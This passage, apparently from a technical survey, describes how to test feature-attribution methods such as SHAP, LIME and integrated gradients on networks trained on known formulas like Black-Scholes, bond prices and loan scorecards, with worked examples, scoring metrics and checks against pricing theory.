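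| Credit scorecard | Thresholds | Easy for baseline Shapley, unusable for gradients |

### Setting the input ranges

Generating data from a formula takes six steps. For a Black-Scholes call with a strike of 100, they might be:

1. Set a range for each input, such as 60 to 140 for the stock price, 10% to 50% for volatility, one month to two years for maturity and 0% to 10% for the interest rate.
2. Draw values within those ranges.
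3. Discard combinations that the model does not allow.
4. Compute the price for each remaining row, and add noise if the test needs it.
5. Add decoy inputs.
6. Save the formula, the ranges, the units, the random seed and a list of the inputs that the formula uses.

The ranges have more influence on the result than they appear to. *Explaining Black-Box Models Through Statistical Inference* describes six artificial loan data sets of 10,000 applicants each. In one of them, an applicant's score is

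0.003 × income + 0.5 × credit score + 250 × debt-to-income ratio + noise

The formula's largest coefficient is more than 80,000 times its smallest, but the three inputs can have similar effects on the formula's score because their ranges differ. Income runs from 30,000 to 125,000, the credit score from 300 to 850 and the ratio from 0 to 1, so they can move the formula's score by 285, 275 and 250 points, respectively. SHAP's average absolute values for the two trained networks were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20, in the same order and almost the same proportions.

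If incomes had ranged only from 60,000 to 70,000, income could have changed the score by at most 30 points. It would have looked about a ninth as important as the credit score, even though its coefficient in the formula was the same. The attribution would be correct for those applicants, but a tester who expected income to rank first would blame the method.

The same thing can happen with options. For a one-year call with the stock price and strike at 100 and volatility at 20%, raising the interest rate from 4.5% to 5.5% adds 0.53 to the call's price, while raising it from 0% to 10% adds 5.30. In the narrow range, a network that ignored the interest rate would lose very little accuracy, so it may not learn the effect in training.

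A range can also be too wide. If the stock price ran from 10 to 1,000 against a strike of 100, about four in five draws would be above 200. At those prices, with a volatility of 20%, a one-year call is worth almost exactly the stock price minus the discounted strike. The network would train mostly on a straight line, and few rows would cover the curved part near the strike.

Another quirk of the loan formula is that its third coefficient is positive, so more debt relative to income makes approval more likely. This causes no problem if the tester compares attributions with the formula, but a tester who relied on common sense about lending would mark the correct sign as wrong.

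### Sampling and rejecting values

The simplest approach is to draw each input independently and uniformly from its range. Any combination within the ranges can then occur, including the points baseline Shapley creates by mixing the explained input's values with the baseline's, so the network is trained on the kind of data the method will evaluate it on. However, real inputs are often correlated, and a test on independent inputs doesn't show how a method handles correlation. The sample also becomes SHAP's background data unless the tester chooses the background separately.

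If a tester divides the volatility range into 1,000 equal slices and draws 1,000 values at random, about 37% of the slices will stay empty. Latin hypercube sampling avoids these gaps by dividing each input's range into equal slices, drawing one value from each slice, and then combining the inputs' values at random. It guarantees even coverage of each input's range but not of the combinations of inputs.

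Latin hypercube sampling matters most when each example takes a lot of computation. Black-Scholes takes so little that a tester can fill gaps in the sample by drawing more rows. Afzali and colleagues used Latin hypercube sampling to generate 200,000 surfaces from the Heston model, but only 10,000 per grid from rough Heston, a variant that takes more computation.

Black-Scholes needs a positive volatility and maturity, so draws without them make no sense. In the Heston model, the variance is certain to stay above zero only if the parameters satisfy the Feller condition, which requires twice the speed of reversion times the long-run variance to be at least the square of the volatility of the variance. With uniform draws over the ranges that Afzali and colleagues sampled, about one parameter set in five would break this condition. The model still gives prices for those sets, so a tester can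 keep or reject them.

Discarding those sets makes the inputs dependent, even though the tester drew them independently, because a high volatility of the variance now occurs only with fast reversion or a high long-run level. As a result, some mixed points lie outside the training region.

### Adding noise

Noise makes the data more realistic but puts a ceiling on how well even a perfect network can predict.

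In one of the loan data sets, the score is 2 × credit history + 2 × loan amount + 1.5 × income level, plus noise with a standard deviation of 2. Each input has three levels. If these are coded as 0, 1 and 2 and occur at their stated frequencies, the inputs produce a variance of 5.62 and the noise adds 4, so the inputs can explain at most 58% of the variance. The two networks explained 55%, which is close to the best possible result but would look poor without this calculation. In the data set with numerical incomes and credit scores, noise makes up only about 0.1% of the score's variance.

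Noise can also change the correct attribution. Another of the loan data sets uses the same score but records only whether the noisy score is above average. An applicant with a good credit history, a high income and a large loan has a score of 7.0 before noise, against an average of 5.4. The rule would certainly approve this applicant without noise, but noise lowers the probability of approval to 0.79. A well-trained network learns that probability, so the tester should compute the exact attribution on the smooth probability instead of the yes-or-no rule.

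### Decoy inputs

A decoy input, which the formula does not use, tests whether a method assigns importance to an irrelevant input. For an option, the stock's expected return is a good decoy because it does not appear in the Black-Scholes formula. The tester should draw the decoy independently of the real inputs, so that it carries no information about the price.

The yes-or-no loan data set has three true drivers (credit history, income level and loan amount) and two decoys (zip code and education level). The researchers trained a standard feed-forward network and a recurrent network, a type usually used for sequences, and computed SHAP's average absolute values:

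| Input | Role | Exact, on the score | SHAP, feed-forward | SHAP, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Driver | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Credit history | Driver | 1.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Income level | Driver | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Education level | Decoy | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Zip code | Decoy | 0 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

Each value in the exact column is the input's coefficient in the linear rule multiplied by the input's average distance from its mean. The networks predict approval, not the score, so these values have different units from SHAP's, and only the order and rough proportions are comparable. Loan amount ranks above credit history, although both have a coefficient of 2, because loan amounts are more spread out.

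SHAP clearly separated drivers from decoys on both networks, but it ranked income above credit history on the recurrent one. These results alone do not show whether SHAP or the network was responsible for that ranking. A tester could check directly by computing the network's exact Shapley values, which would be easy because five inputs with three levels each allow only 243 different applicants.

The published scores make SHAP look worse than this. *Explaining Black-Box Models Through Statistical Inference* reports perfect recall for SHAP (it found all the drivers) but a precision of 0.6 in most cases (60% of the inputs it flagged were drivers). The scoring counted decoys with tiny nonzero values as flagged, so all five inputs were flagged and only three were drivers. Any method that returns a nonzero number for every input would get the same score. For one network the reported precision is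 0.5, which is impossible with five inputs when all three drivers are flagged. A sensible cut-off, fixed in advance, would have given SHAP a perfect score on these data.

Adding decoys makes the test stricter but also produces more false alarms. Two of the loan data sets have five drivers and five decoys. The paper's own method, which runs a significance test between each input and the network's predictions, flagged one decoy on each of the four networks trained on these data sets. With five independent decoys and a 5% significance level, at least one false alarm would occur by chance 23% of the time. The flagged decoys had small effects. In the data set with a yes-or-no outcome, they scored about 0.05, while the weakest true driver scored 0.20 on one network and 0.11 on the other.

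Redundant inputs need different treatment because they carry information about the answer. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) uses a data set with three informative inputs and seven redundant ones. Because a model can rely on a redundant input and still predict well, the paper compares LIME and SHAP explanations with the list of informative inputs and, separately, with the model's own ranking of the inputs.

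The formula's output should never appear among the inputs. *Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* compared networks with and without the Black-Scholes price as an extra input. Including this price lowered the SHAP values of all the other inputs in the 2009 and 2015 test periods.

Finally, inputs are harder to rank when their true coefficients are close together. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) generated 2,000 rows with independent inputs and evenly spaced coefficients, trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees), and ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 cases. With ten inputs, LIME's rankings changed more from run to run when the coefficients ranged from 0.8 to 1 (0.022 apart) than when they ranged from 0.4 to 1 (0.067 apart). Rankings of five inputs were generally more stable than rankings of ten. A tester reporting a good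 score should therefore say if wide spacing made the ranking easier.

### Recording the drivers of each row

A single list of drivers is enough when one formula applies to every row. In *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods*, Moustafa built data in which different groups of rows follow different rules. The 12 rules include a straight line, concentric spheres and a threshold on a sum of squares. Each data set has 10,000 rows and 48 inputs, and records the rule and inputs that produced each label.

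This allows an input to be a driver for one row and a decoy for the next, as can happen when a lender uses separate scorecards for new and existing customers. A method that is right on average could then be wrong about many individual applicants, and checking it against the row-by-row record would reveal those errors. Moustafa generated 4,082 data sets from combinations of the rules, trained a model on each, and chose 11 ranging from the easiest to the hardest to predict. A first trial compared LIME with Anchor, which explains a prediction by a set of sufficient conditions, but the published account gives no scores for either.

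In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, the Banco de España economists Alonso and Carbó (2022) used synthetic data that resembled loan applications and credit ratings. They set the importance of each input themselves and trained a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees to predict default. They then compared the true ranking of inputs with the rankings from SHAP and from permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy drops when one input's values are shuffled among the rows. SHAP was more accurate overall, particularly on the tree ensemble, but the results varied considerably with the data and the model. The comparison covers importance across a whole data set, so it would miss a case like Merton's, where the same input raises the output for some companies and lowers it for others. Alonso and Carbó also acknowledge that their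 inputs are only weakly correlated.

### Synthetic data without a formula

Banks often cannot share customer data, so a synthetic copy is an attractive alternative. In *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, Islam, Weber and colleagues developed a way to generate synthetic data on flight delays. They started with 7.6 million European flights from 2019, grouped similar ones into six clusters, and picked 300 flights from each. They then made 100 copies of each chosen flight, with small random changes to its continuous inputs, which produced 180,000 rows. Each row's delay is a random draw from the range of delays in its cluster.

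No formula connects the inputs to the delay in these data, so the reference attributions have to come from a model. Islam and colleagues use case-based reasoning, which predicts a new case from the most similar stored cases and weights each input when judging similarity. Their additive version multiplies each input's value by its weight, then scales the products to add up to the prediction. For example, input values of 2 and 3 with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 give products of 1 and 0.6. If the prediction is 8, the scaling factor is 5 and the contributions are 5 and 3.

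This reference is much weaker than an exact attribution. The weights measure how much an input matters for finding similar cases, not how it changes the output. If all the values and weights are positive, every contribution has the same sign as the prediction, so the reference cannot show that one input lengthened a delay while another shortened it. A method whose results differ from it might well be right. For a lender, a better compromise would be to imitate the distribution of real customers' inputs but compute the outcome from a known scorecard.

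### Recent work on bonds, defaults and options

Tests from 2025 and 2026 that compare attributions with exact values from a bond, factor or default formula are hard to find. The closest studies apply attribution methods to market data and judge the results in other ways. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Zhang, Chen and Tian, 2025) applies LIME and SHAP to models that predict bond defaults, and uses the contributions to rate how interpretable the models are. The evidence it gives for the ratings is that the ratings agree with intuition.

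*Deep g-Pricing for CSI 300 Index Options with Volatility Trajectories* (2026) used integrated gradients to divide the credit for option prices between the recent path of volatility and a measure of market sentiment. Sentiment received 60.5% for call options with a strike near the current index level. For put options with a strike below it, the path of volatility received 62.2%. Nobody knows the correct shares for these options, but a tester could check the procedure by training the same kind of network on Black-Scholes prices with a random series in place of sentiment, since the correct share for the random series would be zero.

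## Separating errors of the method from errors of the network, and scoring both

When an attribution on a trained network differs from the formula's exact attribution, the error could come from either the method or the network. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle It*, calls this the blame problem and favours testing on models simple enough to read, such as logistic regression. However, a method that succeeds on these models may still fail on a complicated network.

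If the model has few inputs, a tester can also compute the network's exact baseline Shapley values from its outputs alone, without reading its weights. With five inputs, this takes 2⁵ = 32 prices, the same number as for the formula, so there is no good reason to skip this step.

### The four-way comparison

The tester fixes one definition and one baseline, then computes four sets of attributions: the exact values on the formula, the method's estimate on the formula, the exact values on the network, and the method's estimate on the network.

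Take the harder pair of points from the previous section, where the stock rises from 80 to 100 and volatility from 0.10 to 0.40. Suppose a network has learned the four prices imperfectly:

| Stock price | Volatility | Formula | Network | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | +0.06 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3.99 | 4.15 | +0.16 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 6.39 | 6.34 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 15.85 | 15.95 | +0.10 |

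The method under test estimates baseline Shapley by drawing orders at random. It draws ten, and the stock price happens to come first in six of them. The stock price then gets these attributions:

| | On the formula | On the network |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6.70 | 6.83 |
| Estimate from ten orders | 6.15 | 6.27 |

Each difference has its own meaning:

- On the formula, the estimate is 0.55 too low. This is sampling error, since the network plays no part in it.
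- The exact value is 0.13 higher on the network than on the formula. This is network error, since the method plays no part in it.
- On the network, the estimate is 0.56 below the network's own exact value. This is the method's error on the model it was asked to explain.
- The estimate on the network is 0.43 below the exact value on the formula. This is the total error, −0.56 + 0.13.

A tester who computed only the total would understate the method's error, because the network's error partly cancels it.

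A model with hundreds of inputs has too many possible orders to evaluate them all, so they have to be sampled. Two inputs have only two orders and don't require sampling, but they can illustrate the error it introduces. The stock price contributes 3.95 when it comes first and 9.46 when it comes second, so an estimate of its average contribution has a standard error of 0.87 with ten random orders and 0.09 with 1,000.

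The comparison on the formula needs no training, so it makes sense to run it first. A large error there points to a problem with the method, its settings or the software. Lee and colleagues ran a popular software version of DeepLIFT, another attribution method, on a network whose correct attributions they knew, and found that the software did not match the method's published design. If the method does well on the formula but badly on the network, the network probably has kinks or ripples that the formula lacks.

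For each of the other definitions, the tester needs a separate set of exact values on the network. For integrated gradients, the tester can keep doubling the number of steps until the result stops changing. For LIME, the tester can use a fit to a very large sample of perturbed points.

Some published checks cover only one of the four differences. *A deep learning approach for pricing convertible bonds* (2026) computes a network's delta and gamma both by automatic differentiation (exact derivatives from the chain rule) and by making small changes to the input. As the paper points out, this comparison tests the differentiation and not the network's pricing. The two calculations could agree even if the network had learned the wrong slope.

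### Accurate prices with wrong derivatives

According to a catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the central assumption behind tests with known answers is that a model that predicts accurately has learned the intended reasons. This assumption can fail badly for derivatives.

Imagine a network that reproduces Black-Scholes except for a small ripple in the stock price:

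0.01 · sin(50S)

The ripple never moves the price by more than 0.01, or one cent if prices are in dollars. But its derivative is 0.5 · cos(50S), so it can move delta by up to 0.5. The one-year call from the first section has a price of 10.45 and a delta of 0.64, but this network's delta for it could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.14, even though a call's true delta is never above 1. The error in gamma can be larger still, because each derivative multiplies the ripple's amplitude by 50. The true gamma is 0.019, and the ripple can change it by up to 25.

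A ripple this fast repeats every 13 cents. A network trained on a wide range of stock prices would rarely produce one, but milder ripples do occur in practice. In *DeepSVM*, Chakhoyan, Kalici and Malandain (2025) trained a network to price options under the Heston model by penalising violations of the model's pricing equation. The network's prices matched the reference closely, but its delta oscillated near the strike, and in places its gamma was negative, which is impossible for these options. Penalising negative gamma near the strike did little to stabilise the Greeks and made prices less accurate.

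How much the network's error affects an attribution depends on how the method defines attribution. The raw gradient includes the full error in delta, and so does LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood. LIME with a wider neighbourhood averages out the ripple. Baseline Shapley uses only prices, so a one-cent ripple can hardly change it.

### How far price errors can move a Shapley value

Let f be the formula and g the network, and suppose they differ by at most e at every point the calculation evaluates. The baseline Shapley value of an input is a weighted average of terms of the form

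v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Replacing the formula with the network changes each of the two prices by at most e, so it changes each term by at most 2e. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the average also changes by at most 2e.

In the example, the largest price error, e, is 0.16, which gives a bound of 0.32. The actual network errors are 0.13 for the stock price and 0.09 for volatility. A network error reaches the bound only if the network overprices by e every point with the input switched on and underprices by e every point with it switched off, or the reverse.

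The error in the gap between two inputs' Shapley values has the same bound. With two inputs, the gap is f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, x₂), which involves just two prices. With more inputs, it is a weighted average of such differences. A network therefore cannot reverse the order of two inputs whose exact Shapley values are more than 2e apart. In the example, the gap is 2.40, far above 0.32, so volatility is certain to keep its higher rank.

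This also gives a cut-off for decoys. A decoy's Shapley value is exactly zero under the formula, but the network's price errors alone can make it as large as 2e, so only a value above 2e is evidence against the method.

Reports of network accuracy usually give an average error over a test set, which does not show that the network is close to the formula "at every point the calculation evaluates". The worst error may be several times larger, and the test set may lack the mixed points that Shapley methods create by combining inputs from different rows. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues prove in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021) that Shapley values computed from mixed points are stable if the models are close on those points as well as on the data. Closeness on the data alone does not guarantee this. In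 one of their examples, x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical in the data, so the models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 2x₁ + x₃ make nearly the same predictions, but the second doubles the attribution of x₁ and gives x₂ none. The tester should therefore measure e on the 32 points that the calculation evaluates.

### Integrated gradients has no such bound

Integrated gradients depends on derivatives, but a ripple in one input does little harm. The contributions of 0.01 · sin(50S) along the line cancel except at the two ends, which leaves an error of at most 0.02. A ripple in the difference between two inputs is more dangerous:

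a · sin(k(x₁ − x₂))

If both inputs start at the same value and rise by the same amount m, their difference stays at zero along the whole line. The ripple's derivative is then a·k with respect to x₁ and −a·k with respect to x₂ at every point. Integrated gradients therefore adds a·k·m to the first input's attribution and subtracts the same amount from the second's. The price error never exceeds a, but k can be arbitrarily large, so bounding the price error does not bound the attribution error.

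A call option can show this, because the stock price and the strike have the same unit. Let both rise from 100 to 110, with a volatility of 0.20, a maturity of one year and an interest rate of zero. Exact baseline Shapley and integrated gradients happen to agree here: the stock price gets 5.40 and the strike −4.60. Now take a network that equals the formula minus 0.01 · sin(50(S − K)):

| | Stock price | Strike | Total |
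|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, either definition | 5.40 | −4.60 | 0.80 |
| Network, baseline Shapley | 5.40 | −4.61 | 0.80 |
| Network, integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Integrated gradients gives the strike a positive attribution, as if a higher strike made a call more valuable. The usual checks would not catch this error, because the network's price is exactly right at every point on the integration path, the attributions add up to the correct total, and adding integration steps doesn't change the result. Integrated gradients correctly attributes this network's output, so the error is in the network.

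Accurate derivatives limit the error in an integrated-gradients attribution, which is at most the input's move from the baseline times the largest derivative error along the line between them. If delta is never off by more than 0.05, a 10-point move in the stock gives an error of at most 0.5. A tester who plans to score integrated gradients should therefore compare both the network's prices and its Greeks with the formula's along that line.

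### Training on derivatives

Since price errors alone do not control the derivatives, an obvious remedy is to train on the derivatives too. Huge and Savine (2020), in *Differential Machine Learning*, add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

average squared error in prices + λ · average squared error in derivatives

The weight λ sets how much the derivatives count. Automatic differentiation computes the network's derivatives, and training adjusts the network's parameters to bring both prices and derivatives closer to their targets.

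Huge and Savine tested this on a one-year call on a basket of seven assets, under a model with a closed-form price. A network trained on 1,024 simulated payoffs and their derivatives gave more accurate prices than one trained on 65,536 payoffs alone, and the improvement in its deltas was larger. They also priced a worst-of autocallable, which can end early and pays according to the weakest of four stocks. It has no closed-form price, so the reference values came from slow simulations. A network trained on 32,768 payoffs alone had a price error of 1.2 and a delta error of 32.5, and its deltas were "essentially random". A network trained on 8,192 payoffs with derivatives had errors of 0.4 and 2.5. Adding derivatives made simulation take two to five times as long and training twice as long.

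The closest evidence for a Black-Scholes test comes from *Derivative-Informed Operator Learning for Finance*. It trained pairs of networks on 1,200 option prices with all five inputs varying, repeated this with eight random seeds, and measured typical (root-mean-square) errors on 2,000 other options:

| Error in | Prices only | Prices, delta and vega |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.358 | 0.301 |
| Delta | 0.0750 | 0.0638 |
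| Vega | 2.83 | 1.66 |
| Gamma (never a target) | 0.0197 | 0.0179 |

Delta and vega improved for every seed, vega by 41% on average. But a gamma error of 0.018 is still nearly as large as the gamma of the one-year call above. A tester who needs accurate gamma should therefore include it as a target.

The derivatives used as training targets also have to be right. Glasserman and Karmarkar (2025), in *Differential ML with a Difference*, examine digital options, which pay a fixed amount if the stock finishes above the strike and nothing otherwise. On any single simulated path, a tiny change in the starting price almost never changes the payoff, so the simulated derivative is zero. Training on those zeros flattened the network's price curve and raised its price error from 3.86 to 19.71. Training on an unbiased estimate of the derivative instead cut the error to 1.01. A tester with a closed-form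 price can avoid the problem by using the exact Greeks. The credit scorecard from the previous section would cause the same problem.

Training on derivatives changes what the test measures, since most networks in use were not trained this way. A good score for integrated gradients on a derivative-trained network shows that the method works when the slopes are accurate. To learn how it does on ordinary networks, the tester should also train some on prices alone and report both results.

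### Scores and what they miss

Akhavan Rahnama warns that results depend heavily on the choice of score, and suggests rank-based scores for tabular data because users usually see inputs sorted by importance. Rank-based scores suit a list of reasons for refusing a loan, but a trader explaining a day's profit also needs to know how much each input contributed.

Five scores cover most needs:

- Sign agreement is the share of inputs whose attribution has the correct sign. It ignores size, so a slip on a negligible input counts as much as one on the main driver.
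- Rank correlation measures how well two orderings match, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. Testers usually rank by absolute size, which discards the signs.
- Top-k precision is the share of the method's k largest inputs that are among the true k largest. It ignores their order, their signs and everything below the cut.
- Error in money is the average absolute difference from the exact attribution, in the currency of the price. It can hide a wrong sign on a small input, and it grows with the price of the option.
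- The decoy share is the sum of the decoys' absolute attributions divided by the sum for all inputs. It says nothing about mistakes among the real inputs.

Suppose the exact attributions are 8.00 for the stock price, 4.00 for volatility, −3.00 for the strike, 0.50 for the interest rate and zero for a decoy. One method doubles every value. Another makes small errors, returning 7.80, 4.10, −2.90, −0.10 and 0.30 in the same order. A third returns the exact values except for the strike, which it gives as +3.00.

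| Score | Values doubled | Small slips | Strike reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement, real inputs | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Top-three precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average error in money | 3.10 | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| Decoy share | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The method with small errors is the most useful of the three for most purposes, but it has the worst rank correlation and decoy share. All three methods have the same top-three precision.

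OpenXAI, an open-source toolkit for comparing attribution methods, has six measures of what it calls ground-truth faithfulness:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k inputs that the two lists have in common |
| Rank agreement | Share that are in both lists at the same position |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same position and sign |
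| Rank correlation | Match between the two full orderings |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of inputs in the same relative order |

For the first four metrics, OpenXAI combines the results over all values of k. When k is three, the method that reversed the strike's sign gets full marks for feature and rank agreement but two-thirds on the two metrics that include the sign. None of the six metrics measures the error in money, so the method that doubled every value gets a perfect score on all of them.

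OpenXAI treats the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct attributions. Akhavan Rahnama objects that these coefficients are the same for every case and so describe the model as a whole. A tester who knows the formula can keep the six measures and replace the coefficients with the exact attribution at each explained point.

Measuring a network's quality also takes several scores. *HARP-Net* (2026) describes an option-pricing network trained for hedging, without the Greeks as targets. Of the models compared, this network had the lowest gamma residuals on three datasets but the lowest vega residuals on only two. The paper concludes that better hedging does not necessarily improve every measure of the derivatives.

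### Chance, seeds and repeated runs

With only five inputs, a random ranking can score well. If three of the five are drivers, its top-three precision averages 0.6, and it finds all three one time in ten. Its expected feature agreement, averaged over k from one to five, is also 0.6. Five of the 120 possible orderings, or 4%, have a rank correlation of 0.9 or more with the true ranking.

Every score therefore needs a random baseline. The tester shuffles each set of attributions among the inputs, computes the score, and repeats this a thousand times. A second baseline, which uses the same ranking for every explained point, is harder to beat. If the stock price is the top driver for 90% of the options in the test, a method that always ranks the stock price first will be right about the top driver 90% of the time without using any information about the option.

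One trained network is not enough either, because training starts from random weights and two runs can produce different slopes. In *Derivative-Informed Operator Learning for Finance*, training on delta and vega cut the gamma error by 27% with one seed, but the average improvement over all eight seeds was 5%, and individual results ranged from a 73% deterioration to a 48% improvement. Lee and colleagues use five initialisations and report the mean and standard deviation.

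Sampling methods need repeated runs on the same network and the same explained point. The spread of the runs measures sampling noise, which more samples per run will reduce. The distance between their average and the network's exact value measures bias, which may remain however many samples are used. With five networks and 20 runs on each, the tester can separate both errors from the variation between networks, as long as the 100 results aren't pooled into one standard deviation.

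### What to report

A reader should be able to find the following in a report of such a test:

- the formula, the input ranges, the excluded combinations, the noise and the decoys
- the definition of attribution, the baseline or background data, and how the tester computed the exact values
- the network's design, its training targets and the number of seeds
- the network's typical and largest price errors, measured at the points the attribution method evaluates, and its derivative errors if the method uses gradients
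- all four sets of attributions, with the sampling error and the network error shown separately
- at least one score each for signs, order, money and decoys, with any cut-off chosen in advance
- the same scores for random rankings and for one fixed ranking
- the spread across seeds and, separately, across repeated runs
- the worst explained points as well as the averages
- the software version and settings, and the code if possible

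## Checking signs, monotonicity and curvature against pricing theory

Sometimes a tester has no agreed number to compare an attribution with, either because the network was trained on market prices, which follow no known formula exactly, or because users disagree on how to define an attribution. Pricing theory still rules out some answers, such as a negative attribution for a rise in the stock price when explaining a call's price.

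Chen and Gao turn restrictions like this into formal requirements. Under each one, if the model has a certain property, its attributions must have a matching one.

### Four requirements

Let f be the model, x the point being explained, b the baseline and Aᵢ(x) the attribution of input i. Suppose f never falls when input i rises, and xᵢ is above bᵢ.

- Sign: the attribution must not be negative, so Aᵢ(x) ≥ 0.
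- Monotonicity: if xᵢ rises further while the baseline and the other inputs stay the same, Aᵢ(x) must not fall.
- Curvature: the attribution per unit of the move, Aᵢ(x)/(xᵢ − bᵢ), must not rise with xᵢ if the slope of f decreases, and must not fall if the slope increases.
- Ordering: if one asset's price f is always at least as sensitive to the input as another's price g, so that ∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ ∂g/∂xᵢ everywhere, then the input's attribution for f must be at least as large as for g. The inputs that the two assets share must have the same values and baselines.

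The directions reverse for an input that lowers the price. A bond's interest rate should therefore have a negative attribution that grows in size as the rate rises, but by less with each percentage point. A fifth requirement, to stay inside the training region, matters mainly when inputs move together.

The ordering requirement is useful for hedging. If an investor buys a rate-sensitive asset and sells a less sensitive one, the attribution for the combined position should show the remaining exposure.

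For a European option on a stock without dividends, Black-Scholes gives these directions:

| Input that rises | Call price | Put price |
|---|---|---|
| Stock price | Rises, with increasing slope | Falls, by less and less |
| Strike | Falls | Rises |
| Volatility | Rises | Rises |
| Interest rate | Rises | Falls |
| Maturity | Rises, unless the interest rate is negative | Can do either |

The effect of maturity on a put's value is easy to get wrong. With the stock at 60, a strike of 100, an interest rate of 5% and a volatility of 20%, a European put is worth 38.76 with three months left but 35.18 with a year left, because the holder has to wait longer for the money. A tester who required a positive attribution for maturity would therefore reject a correct negative one.

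### Which methods satisfy them

Chen and Gao prove that baseline Shapley satisfies all four requirements and that integrated gradients satisfies all except monotonicity.

Baseline Shapley averages price differences in which only input i changes, from bᵢ to xᵢ. If the price f never falls when that input rises, no difference has the wrong sign. Raising xᵢ also cannot reduce any difference, because the price at xᵢ cannot fall and the price at bᵢ stays the same. Dividing a difference by xᵢ − bᵢ gives the slope of a straight line between two points on the price curve, and this slope decreases as xᵢ rises if the curve flattens. The weights in the average are positive, so the attribution has all three properties too.

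For integrated gradients, the attribution per unit is the average slope along the line from the baseline to the explained point. If the slope is never negative, its sign is right. On a flattening curve, the average slope falls when xᵢ rises, because the points on the line shift to where the curve is flatter.

This shift is also why integrated gradients can break monotonicity. A small rise in xᵢ changes the attribution at the rate

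∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt + (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ t · ∂²f/∂xᵢ² dt

where both derivatives are taken at the point a fraction t of the way along the line. The first term is the average slope, and the second is the effect of shifting the line. If the curve gets steeper, both terms are positive and the attribution rises. If it flattens, the second term is negative and can outweigh the first.

The ordering requirement follows from the sign requirement. If f is always more sensitive to the input than g, then f − g never falls when the input rises, so the input's attribution for f − g is not negative. For both methods, this attribution equals the attribution for f minus the attribution for g, so the attribution for f is at least as large as the attribution for g.

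Other versions of the Shapley value can break monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example for the version that fills in absent inputs using only rows that match the present ones. The model is 100x + y, and the data contain three equally common rows (x, y): (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 lowers y's attribution from 16.1 to −7.9, although the output rises. This happens because y = 1 often appears in the data with x = 0, where the output is low.

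### The bond example

Chen and Gao use a zero-coupon bond, whose price is c·exp(−rT), to show the weakness of integrated gradients. They set the baseline to zero for both the rate r and the face value c, and hold the maturity T fixed.

The derivative with respect to the rate is −T·c·exp(−rT). At a fraction t of the way along the line, the rate is tr and the face value is tc, so integrated gradients gives the rate

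−rT·c · ∫₀¹ t·exp(−t·rT) dt = −c · [1 − (1 + rT)·exp(−rT)] / (rT)

For a face value of 100, a maturity of 30 years and a rate of 6%, rT is 1.8 and the attribution is −100 × (1 − 2.8 × 0.1653)/1.8 = −29.8. At 10%, rT is 3 and the attribution is −100 × (1 − 4 × 0.0498)/3 = −26.7.

Baseline Shapley averages two orders. If the rate changes first, the face value is still zero and the price does not move. If the rate changes second, the price falls from c to c·exp(−rT). The average is

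−½ · c · [1 − exp(−rT)]

| | Rate of 6% | Rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Bond price | 16.53 | 4.98 |
| Rate's attribution, integrated gradients | −29.84 | −26.70 |
| Rate's attribution, baseline Shapley | −41.74 | −47.51 |

The higher rate lowers the bond's price by 11.55, yet integrated gradients attributes a smaller price reduction to the rate than it did at the lower rate. To match the total price change, it lowers the face value's contribution by 14.70, although the face value is 100 in both cases. On the line to the 10% point, the bond is already heavily discounted by the time the face value is large, so further increases in the rate reduce the price only a little.

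The size of the rate's attribution peaks where rT is about 1.79, which means a rate of 5.98% for a 30-year bond and 17.9% for a ten-year bond. Chen and Gao associate the problem with long-term bonds and very high interest rates, such as those of the 1980s, but 5.98% is not a very high rate.

Both methods satisfy the curvature requirement. The rate's attribution per percentage point shrinks in magnitude from −4.97 to −2.67 under integrated gradients and from −6.96 to −4.75 under baseline Shapley.

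The zero baseline for the face value is artificial, since nobody compares a bond with one that pays nothing. If the baseline has a face value of 100, only the rate differs, and both methods attribute the whole price change to the rate (−83.5 at 6% and −95.0 at 10%). Integrated gradients can break monotonicity only when at least two inputs differ from the baseline.

Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, questions whether monotonicity is always necessary. An attribution describes the move from the baseline to the explained point, while the monotonicity requirement concerns a further move from that point. To explain the further move, one can use the values before it as the baseline. For the bond, with a baseline rate of 6% and face value of 100, both methods attribute −11.55 to the rate's rise to 10%.

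### Options from 2008

Chen and Gao also tested the requirements on networks trained on S&P 500 index options. They collected 123,969 option records from the 253 trading days of 2008 and trained one network on calls and another on puts. Each had two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, and took the index level, interest rate, maturity, strike and volatility as inputs. The root-mean-square error on the quarter of the records used for testing was 3.73 for calls and 3.85 for puts. Because the split was random, records from the same day could be in both the training and the test data, so these errors are weak evidence of how the networks would do on a new day.

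The networks learned market prices, so theory provided properties to check but no exact values. When Chen and Gao varied the index level between 1,300 and 1,500, both methods showed the expected pattern for a call and the expected curvature for a put.

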